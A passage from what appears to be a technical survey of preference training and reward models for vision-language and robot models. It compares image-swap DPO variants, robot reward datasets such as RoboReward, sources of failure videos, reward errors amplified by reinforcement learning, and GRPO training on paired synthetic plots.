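| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Without preference training, the two models score 59.14 and 62.46. S-VCO trails mDPO by 0.6 to 0.8 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, where it led clearly in its own paper, and leads by 0.1 to 0.3 on LLaVA-OneVision. One reason may be that Deng and colleagues trained mDPO on both images in each pair, each with its own answer, which gives it some of S-VCO's symmetry. mDPO also has an anchor, which the original S-VCO lacks. Removing the anchor from Deng and colleagues' own method lowered its score by 2.2 points, more than removing any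 other part they tested.

That method, IC-VCO, puts both images into one prompt and asks the policy to answer about the first or the second, so $Z$ cancels. It has the best average in all four columns, by 0.26 to 1.24 points. But with edited images, it lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score from 74.5 to 70.5 on AMBER's questions about relations between objects, while S-VCO raised it to 79.2. The data alone can't explain the loss, because S-VCO used the same edits, only 828 of which change a relation.

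Deng and colleagues also compared ordinary DPO with a version that compares images instead of answers. The image version scored 1.97 points lower with generated images and 0.56 lower with edited ones. They attribute the lower scores to the missing $Z$ term. The smaller gap with edited images fits that explanation, since $Z$ should differ less between similar images, but the two versions also teach the policy different comparisons. Edited images helped every method in the table, by 0.08 to 1.11 points.

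### No separate reward model yet

All of these methods train the answering model itself. The separate reward models that Li and colleagues tested for text shortcuts compare two answers for the same image. The caption scorer that Li and colleagues trained on one-word edits compares across images, but the captions change too. None of these studies trained a separate reward model to score the same answer higher with one image than with another.

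A separate reward model would avoid the dispute about $Z$, because its score can be any number and doesn't have to be a ratio of probabilities. But this also makes the image-only shortcut easier, because the model could add the same amount to the score of every answer about a natural-looking photograph. A policy can't do this because its probabilities must add up to one. Using crops as rejected images would therefore probably be riskier for a reward model than for mDPO, and pairs in which each image has its own correct answer would matter more.

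## Robot reward models: one video, several instructions

Robotics has separate reward models that learn to score the same text differently depending on the evidence. The evidence is a video of a robot at work, the text is an instruction such as "Pull the drawer out", and the score measures how much of the instruction the robot completed. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained such models by pairing one video with several instructions, and one instruction with complete and shortened videos.

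### Why successful demonstrations teach little about failure

Most public robot videos show successes, because researchers record them to train robots by imitation. Open X-Embodiment, the main source for RoboReward, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. All of them deserve the top score, so a reward model can fit them perfectly by always giving it.

The scene often reveals the task. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for policies, the models that choose a robot's actions. If a picture shows a chest of drawers, the instruction is probably to open a drawer, so a policy can ignore the instruction and still copy the demonstration. The instruction matters only if it adds information about the right action that the picture doesn't provide. For a reward model, it has to add information about the score that the video doesn't provide, which it can't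 do if every video comes with only one instruction.

Training on successes can make a reward model worse. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on unaltered demonstrations and on RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures on one type of robot. This training raised the model's average error from 1.03 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale. The model had probably learned to give the other types of robot the top score, because it had seen them only in successful demonstrations.

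### Changing the instruction or cutting the video short

The score depends on the final state of the video:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | no change relevant to the instruction |
| 2 | a small but insufficient change |
| 3 | good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | one minor requirement missed |
| 5 | all requirements met |

Lee and colleagues chose graded scores because simulated robots learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure label. To produce examples with low scores, they relabelled successful videos in four steps:

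1. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four other instructions for which the same video would earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, writes the instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks them against the video and the scoring rules, and inconsistent sets go back for another attempt.

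In one video, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. This counts as partial progress on the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" and no progress on "clean the pot on the stove." The researchers also cut successful videos off at early, middle and late points, kept the original instructions, and used GPT-5 mini to check the scores for these clips too.

Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction, so it resembles an answer-edit pair. Cutting the video resembles an evidence-swap pair. Neither is crossed, because there is no second video in which a robot carries out the new instruction. A relabelled instruction therefore never earns 5 points, and its wording may reveal that a model wrote it. A shortened video may end with the arm in mid-movement. Using both methods weakens each cue, but a reward model could still give the top score only to original-sounding instructions with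 complete-looking videos, without checking whether the two match. Lee and colleagues report no baseline that omits the video or the instruction.

The dataset has 54,135 examples, with 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. These include 9,337 RoboArena episodes with human scores, although the paper describes all the examples as automatically generated. A person checked every test example and discarded those with an unjustified score.

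### What the relabelled instructions contributed

The table shows the average error of the 4-billion-parameter model, where lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and unaltered demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

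Relabelling reduced the error by 0.375, but this only brought it back to about its level before training. Adding shortened videos reduced it by another 0.230. The researchers did not test shortened videos alone, so each method's share of the reduction could be different if they were added in the other order.

Most of the benchmark was made with the same procedure as the training data, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that procedure's edits. The altered examples made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. That is a weak test of transfer, because the model had already trained on other RoboArena failures. Leaving RoboArena out of the training data would show whether a model can learn anything about real failures from relabelled successes.

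*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of machine-written wording by borrowing instructions from other demonstrations. Each instruction is correct for one demonstration and incorrect for another, so its style can't be used to predict whether it is correct. The reward model evaluates short sequences of actions. The method skips instructions borrowed from demonstrations that look too similar to the current one, since those instructions might still be correct.

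The researchers tested robots on altered tasks in simulation. Average success over four groups of tasks was 24.8% after imitation alone, 31.3% after reinforcement learning without relabelling, and 41.0% with the full method. Training the reward model on examples with either a swapped instruction or swapped actions, all marked as wrong, gave only 31.8%. Discouraging overconfident scores raised this to 35.8%. Adding examples that swap both the instruction and the actions raised it to 40.5%. The researchers left these examples unlabelled because some may happen to be right.

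### Twenty-two models and two robot tasks

Lee and colleagues compared their two reward models with 20 general vision-language models from 2025. RoboReward-8B, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error (0.665), followed by GPT-5 mini (0.691) and the larger GPT-5 (0.811). RoboReward-4B came fourth. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh (0.906). The worst model had an error of 1.607.

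GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it planned and checked the labels, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. RoboReward-8B's error varied from 0.10 to 1.39 across the 23 parts of the benchmark.

The researchers then used different rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
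| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

Gemini made some basic errors, such as giving 5 points to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 points to one that opened it.

### Rewording the instruction, or swapping it

A reward model trained on altered instructions might learn to mark down any unfamiliar wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with label-preserving pairs. They reworded the instructions for 2,390 videos from RoboReward's benchmark without changing the correct score. The hardest rewordings replaced a description of an action with a description of its goal, or the reverse. With these rewordings, RoboReward-8B gave 11.4% of videos both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). The rate was 25.7% for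 Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built on, and 30.0% for GPT-5.1. Training on altered instructions seems to have made the model more consistent.

*TOPReward* (2026) reports a crossed test with 20 tasks, in which a reward model scores every video under every instruction. The scores are rescaled so that a video or instruction with high scores everywhere gains no advantage. Robometer-4B, another public robot reward model, gave 14.9% of the total score to the correct video-instruction pairs, compared with 5% for guessing. TOPReward reached 42.0% without further training, using the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete.

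TOPReward did much worse at noticing unfinished tasks. When *ProgressCompass* (2026) cut videos short, TOPReward's scores were off by 50.3 points out of 100 and Robometer's by 32.7. That test had only 15 altered examples, covering three kinds of change. Still, recognising the task and judging whether it is finished appear to be separate skills, which may be why RoboReward needed both relabelled instructions and shortened videos.

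### Four ways to collect failures

Edited successes may not resemble the mistakes that robots make. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of more realistic failures on five tasks. A failed video can differ from a successful one in more than the mistake, so the two are not a strict minimal pair. The table lists the sources from most to least expensive.

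| Source | How the failure comes about | What else differs from a robot's success | Videos per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | an operator moves the arm through a planned mistake, resets the objects and replays the motion | little besides the arm's path | 5 |
| Robot's own attempts | the policy π0 tries the task | anything the policy happens to do | 20 |
| Human video | a person makes a planned mistake | a hand replaces the robot | 20 |
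| Simulation | a program alters one stage of a successful run | appearance, physics and starting positions | 30 |

The paper ranks its four video sources by cost but gives no hours or prices. Collecting the robot's own attempts costs about half as much per video as guiding it by hand, and human videos need no robot. Simulation requires a digital copy of each scene, but after that new failures cost almost nothing. The simulator also labels its videos automatically, giving 0.2 points for each of five milestones reached, while people have to label videos from the other three sources. The simulated failures come closest to minimal pairs, because the program keeps a successful run up to a chosen stage and then introduces an error, such as opening the gripper too early.

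Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used each source to adapt Robometer. Their offline test has 250 videos, 50 per task, which people scored for partial success. The videos show attempts by two policies other than π0, so no reward model had trained on failures from the policies in the test. With five training videos per task, hand-guided failures helped most. Robometer ranked attempts better after training on human videos than on the robot's own failures, even though the human videos show no robot.

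More data did not always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task worked about as well as five hand-guided videos, but with twenty, Robometer did worse than with no adaptation. Adding up to ten simulated failures per task helped, but adding 25 to 30 hurt performance. Training also ran longer on larger datasets, so overtraining could be the cause.

### Forty per cent success with the base reward

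The researchers then trained π0 by reinforcement learning on three of the tasks, with 20 test trials for each task and reward model. With unadapted Robometer, success was 80% for removing a lid, 35% for pouring and 5% for stacking cups, an average of 40%. With the adapted versions, average success ranged from 60% to 73.3%. Hand-guided failures gave the best result, but the gap between the best and worst sources is 8 successes in 60 trials, which could be due to chance.

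On the cup task, training with unadapted Robometer sharply reduced π0's success rate, which had been 45%. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any, because it was scoring the scene rather than the task. The training reward also included a human label for success, but this did not prevent the drop. Failures filmed in the same scene address this shortcut, because the stacked cups then appear with low scores as well as high ones.

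### Does offline accuracy predict robot learning?

The results of the two studies seem to differ on how well offline tests of a reward model predict a robot's success. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared 15 combinations of reward and task on a real robot. The robot's success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward ranked attempts and 0.24 with how well it detected success, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

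One difference is the range of reward models. Lee and colleagues included an untrained model and versions from different stages of training, so some were much worse than others. Four of the five rewards in the later study were adapted versions already chosen for their offline scores. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same. If $r$ is the correlation over the full range and $u$ is the fraction of the original spread that remains, the new correlation is

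$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the relation is linear and the noise is equal in both studies, reducing the spread to 29% of its original size would be enough to lower 0.83 to 0.40.

The real-robot results are also noisier. With 20 trials, the measured success rate has a standard error of 11 points if the true rate is 50%. With 15 combinations, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.14 to 0.76. Lee and colleagues' offline tests used the same simulated tasks and measured the error of a single score per episode. In the later study, however, the test videos came from other policies, and the robot received rewards throughout each attempt plus the human label.

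The two results are therefore consistent. Offline scores can identify a broken reward, as they did for unadapted Robometer on the cup task, but they are a poor guide for choosing among decent ones. Similarly, the caption scorers with better benchmark scores did not choose better captions.

### The right action on the wrong object

A reward model that is accurate on average can also make a specific error that training then amplifies. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle one of several drawers. With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. With RoboReward-8B, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. When the reward came from the simulator's report of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer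 failures by 1.6.

Before this training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. These made up 17% of all failures, so a reward model that guessed on them and was otherwise unchanged would still be right 84% of the time overall.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the initial policy. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $p(c)$ the share of attempts with outcome $c$, then under weak training

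$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \text{mean reward for } c - \text{mean reward for all attempts}$$

An outcome becomes more common during training if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if successes score higher. Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. The corresponding averages for RoboReward-8B were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.79. Developers can check for this before training with a few hundred labelled attempts. The check was right in all nine of the paper's studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction in advance.

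In simulation, they largely fixed the problem by putting every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position and scoring the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points. They recommend training on examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object.

Relabelling could supply such examples by naming a different drawer for the same video. But RoboReward gives GPT-5 mini conflicting instructions. They list handling the wrong object as a reason for a score of 1, but also require GPT-5 mini to reject a task instruction whose main object doesn't match the one in the video. This check may have removed many of the examples that would have taught RoboReward to distinguish between drawers.

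## Reinforcement learning on pairs of scenes that differ in one fact

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye and colleagues compute the reward with a program that compares each answer with the known correct one, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. Their study therefore tests whether paired tasks make the policy, a vision-language model that answers questions, use its images. It doesn't show whether a learned reward model would use the images.

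The policies are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training method, GRPO, has the policy write five responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### Training on grey canvases

Ye and colleagues first trained the smaller model on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They varied what came with each question during training, then tested each version of the model on 601 new problems. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

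| Shown with the question in training | Gain, images at test | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, no images at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Caption of the diagram | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

Training on grey canvases instead of diagrams recovered about half of the gain, so a large part of the improvement didn't come from seeing diagrams in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model it recovered 78% (95% interval 64% to 92%), although this figure comes from one run of each kind. The trained models do use the diagrams at test, since the gains nearly vanish without images.

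Some of it came from learning to state answers clearly, but not all of it. On the 497 problems where the untrained model already gave a readable answer, grey canvases still recovered 51% of the gain.

The mathematics results of *SeePhys Pro* showed that a model can improve after training with black images even when the questions were chosen because they need the image. *SeePhys Pro* also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 physics problems that GPT-5 mini had judged to need their diagrams. The test presents each problem in four versions, which move the information step by step from the text into the image. Accuracy on the text-only version rose from 9.9% to 18.3% after training with the original images and to 20.9% after training with black ones. On the image-only version, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% and 13.0%, respectively. The gap between the two versions grew from 3.5 points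 to 7.5 and 7.9.

### Higher scores, worse at locating points

A benchmark score combines several skills, so Ye and colleagues tested two of them separately, using pairs of plots with different correct answers. In the reading test, an arrow marks a point in a plot and the model reads its coordinate. In the locating test, the question only names the point, so the model has to find it first. Geometry training raised pair accuracy on the reading test by 14.3 points with real diagrams and 13.8 with grey canvases. On the locating test, pair accuracy rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases.

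Longer training with real diagrams made locating worse. The table follows two runs of the smaller model.

| | Untrained | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry accuracy, run 1 | 17.5% | 43.1% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Locating points, run 1 | 45.5% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Geometry accuracy, run 2 | 17.5% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| Locating points, run 2 | 45.5% | 46.5% | 44.7% | 41.3% |

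A developer who looked only at geometry accuracy would see a large gain at step 400 and miss the drop in locating. The cause of the drop is unclear because these runs, unlike the shorter ones, also trained the part of the model that processes images, used unfiltered data and rewarded the answer's format. The drop does not always occur. In the larger model, 100 steps of ordinary training with real diagrams improved locating by 3.5 points.

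Learned reward models can lose visual skills too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that HPSv3, a reward model for generated images, scores 12.9 points lower on visual tests than the model it was built on. They also report that adding training pairs with one image and two prompts restores much of this skill in their own reward model.

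Other studies of reinforcement learning with answer checks disagree about whether it improves perception. *Perception-R1* (2025) found no significant change on 50 problems, but this is weak evidence because in one comparison the trained and untrained models differed on only six problems, and even a five-to-one split isn't statistically significant. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that such training improved mainly perception when the model had first learned from good examples of reasoning in text. Without those examples, it modestly improved both perception and textual reasoning.

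### Moving point K8

For their own training data, Ye and colleagues wrote a program that draws labelled points in a coordinate plot. One plot has eight points, and the lowest, K8, is at (−1, −1). The question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In the second plot, K8 is at (6, −1) and everything else is the same, so K8 is still the lowest point but the answer changes from −1 to 6.

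The question doesn't name K8, so the policy has to find the lowest point before it can read the coordinate. Ye and colleagues call this skill discovery. A second question about the same plots asks only for the label of the lowest point. The data contain equal numbers of three kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Change between the plots | Coordinate answer | Label answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves | the lowest point moves sideways | changes | stays the same |
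| Target changes | a different point becomes the lowest | changes | changes |
| Answer stays the same | something irrelevant to the question | stays the same | stays the same |

The correct answer therefore changes in half of the pairs and stays the same in the other half. The program produced 720 pairs of plots with 8 or 12 points. With two questions about each plot, this gives 2,880 training examples.

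The reward for a response is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. GRPO compares only the five responses to the same question about the same plot. The two plots in a pair are separate training examples, and nothing in the reward links them.

### Checking that a question needs the image and can be learned

Before training, Ye and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model answer every training question 16 times with the plot and 16 times without it. Without the plot, it was right in 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3%. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the plot helps.

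The success rate with the image also shows whether the policy can learn from a question. If all five responses are right or all five are wrong, correctness gives GRPO no reason to prefer one over another. For a success rate $p$, the probability of getting both right and wrong responses is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is 94% for $p = 0.5$, 23% for $p = 0.05$ and 1.5% for $p = 0.003$. In 93% of the training examples, the image helped and the 16 attempts with it included both right and wrong answers.

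Other researchers check existing questions in similar ways. *VisNec* (2026) measures how much the image reduces a model's loss on the correct answer. *VisualFLIP* replaces the image with noise and drops questions for which the model's probabilities for the answer options barely change. *See2Think* (2026) has one model describe the image and another answer from the description alone, and removes the question if at least three of five attempts succeed. This filter is stricter, but it also removes questions that depend on the image if the relevant details can be put into words. The results of all these checks depend on the model used.

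For the final test, Ye and colleagues set five conditions in advance. The untrained model had to get between 20% and 80% of the discovery questions right, do better when told which point to read, and score zero without the image. Accuracy with a caption written without knowledge of the question had to be at most half the accuracy with the image. Finally, simple classifiers had to fail to distinguish the two plots in a pair, which guards against traces of editing. New scenes with 20 points met all five conditions. Scenes with 8 and 12 points, the sizes used in training, failed the caption condition because a caption can list that many points fairly well.

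### Finding targets in denser plots

On the 20-point scenes, discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. These figures score each question separately and include pairs whose answer stays the same. Pair accuracy, a stricter measure, rose from 28% to 80% when the target moved and from 26% to 78% when a different point became the target.

When grey canvases replaced the images at test, discovery accuracy was zero before and after training. It was exactly zero partly by accident, because the models answered "0", which is never a correct coordinate in these scenes. On another set of scenes, every model's accuracy without the image was 7% to 8%, about what always guessing the same one of the 14 possible coordinates would achieve.

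The next table compares several kinds of training after 30 steps, with results averaged over three runs. The last column gives pair accuracy on the 600 pairs of plots used earlier to test locating. Ye and colleagues built these pairs before they built the training data.

| Training | Discovery, 20 points | Named point, 20 points | Named point, older pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 62.0% | 76.8% |
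| Real plots | 74.8% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Grey canvases | 39.5% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Real plots with captions | 54.5% | not reported | 81.1% |
| Real plots, with the target named | 70.7% | 96.5% | 92.8% |

Grey canvases had recovered at least half of the gain on geometry problems, but here they recovered none of the discovery gain. This comparison has a weakness, because a policy that sees only grey canvases almost never answers correctly and so gets little reward to learn from. At the end of training, it answered correctly 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for the policy that saw real plots.

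Ye and colleagues ran a better control by keeping the real plots but adding to each training question a caption that often contained the answer. This policy was also right 97% to 99% of the time by the end of training. But when tested with the image alone, it had gained only 12.0 points in discovery, compared with 32.3 for training without captions. High reward in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has learned the skill. The captions did not eliminate the gain, perhaps because some were incomplete and the policy still had to look at the plot.

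Naming the target in the training questions made little difference. Policies trained on those questions never practised discovery, but they practised finding the lowest point and reading the coordinate of a named point, and could combine the two.

### Mixing in ordinary questions

Training only on plots made the policy worse at ordinary tasks, so Ye and colleagues mixed in questions from ViRL39K, a public visual reasoning dataset, while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The MathVista benchmark tests mathematics with images, and the BLINK benchmark tests visual perception.

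| Share of plots in training | Discovery, 20 points | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% | not reported | not reported |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% | not reported | not reported |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

When plots made up one third of the training mixture, the policy kept over 80% of the discovery gain and avoided the losses. But better discovery barely helped on the ordinary benchmarks, where the policy gained only about 1 point. On ViRL39K, it did worse than the policy trained on ordinary questions alone. Each mixture had only one run, so small differences are weak evidence.

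The losses after training on plots alone may be due more to answer format than to vision. On ViRL39K they occurred mostly in multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. None of the plot questions are multiple choice.

Transfer was also limited among the synthetic tests. Pair accuracy on the older named-point plots reached 94.8% after 100 steps. On plots where an arrow marks the point to read, it rose only from 67.3% to 70.7%, and by 5.3 points in a second run. Accuracy on tables could hardly improve because it was already 99.3%.

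### How much does pairing itself contribute?

Ye and colleagues did not run an unpaired control. Such a control could use 2,880 questions from 1,440 unrelated scenes, with one plot per scene and the same question types and range of answers. Without this control, we can't tell whether the policy learned discovery because the scenes came in pairs or because it couldn't answer the questions without looking.

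The second explanation seems more likely. The same question about the lowest point recurs across many scenes with different answers, so the policy could infer little from its wording even if every scene appeared only once. Each plot already serves as an evidence swap for all the others. The close match between two plots might still help in other ways, for example by preventing the policy from guessing the answer from the overall layout, but GRPO never compares the two plots directly.

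Pairing also wasn't sufficient in another of their experiments, where training on a second collection of 3,000 pairs improved the reading of marked values by 15 to 23 points in four configurations but did not improve locating. What the question requires the policy to do seems to matter more than whether its images come in pairs.

The closest test of pairing comes from supervised training on video. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) altered real clips so that the answer to a question changed. For example, a clip of someone opening a rice cooker shows the person closing it when played backwards. They compared two training sets, each with 217,000 altered examples and the same balance of sources and answers. In one set, 29.4% of the examples had a counterpart from the same footage with a different answer, while the other set had no such counterparts.

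Training on the paired set gave an average of 61.6 over twelve benchmark scores, compared with 60.3 for the unpaired set, even though the unpaired set covered 22% more videos. This 1.3-point lead is small. In a longer run of the same model on the full set of altered clips, the average fell by slightly more than that (1.4 points) between two successive checkpoints and then recovered. Training on the paired set gave higher scores on changes of state (by 4.5 points) and lower scores on counting (by 3.1).

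The most striking difference was in questions about playback speed. The model got both members right in 96.7% of pairs after paired training and 84.4% after unpaired training. Neither training set contained matched pairs for speed, so this gain must have come indirectly from other pairs or from chance differences between the runs.

Adding the altered clips as a whole to ordinary training data at the same budget had a much larger effect, raising the average from 61.5 to 66.0 and accuracy on speed questions by 38 points. So most of that benefit seems to come from questions whose answers depend on what changes in the video. Matched pairs seem to contribute less, and their contribution is less certain.

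### From plots to photographs and documents

With a plotting program, researchers know every coordinate, can change one without leaving traces, and can make all answers about equally likely. Photographs are harder to use because someone has to confirm the correct answer, an edited photograph may look artificial, and a policy can often guess an answer, such as that a banana is yellow, without using the image. Ye and colleagues present the plots as a testbed and say that researchers must first measure how much a question about a natural image depends on the image.

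Some evidence suggests that exact answer checks can work outside plots. *ViCrit* (2025) inserts one error into a caption of about 200 words and rewards a model for finding the wrong words. Ye and colleagues point out that *ViCrit* reports benchmark gains but no comparison with training without images. This comparison matters because the edited caption may contradict itself, which could let the model find the error without using the image. The captions in Li and colleagues' one-word edits could sometimes have the same problem.

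Image generators can also carry skills learned from simple shapes over to natural scenes. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) trained a generator only on coloured shapes. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 71.6% of the time, and it also improved at position and counting on a separate benchmark. These results are for drawing, which is a different task from answering questions about a photograph, such as how many cups it shows.

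Training is also limited by what the policy's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers, can represent. Ye and colleagues kept the encoder fixed when training on plots, so the policy learned to make better use of information it already received. Kim and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read relative playback speed from their video encoder's output with 86.7% accuracy, while a model trained on ordinary captions and questions answered at chance, about 34%. Adding altered clips to the training data raised the model's accuracy to 92.8%. When they used a different encoder, the classifier could barely read the speed from its output. The same clips then left the model near chance at that stage of training, and it reached only 55.7% by the end. Questions that require a small detail in a photograph may therefore teach a policy nothing if its encoder loses that detail.

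A policy may have learned the answer to a question about a document in earlier training, but it can't have learned the position of a randomly placed point. Training on documents therefore has to give the policy an incentive to follow the document when it contradicts what the policy learned earlier. The plots never create such a conflict, so success on them is only weak evidence of how a policy would handle one.
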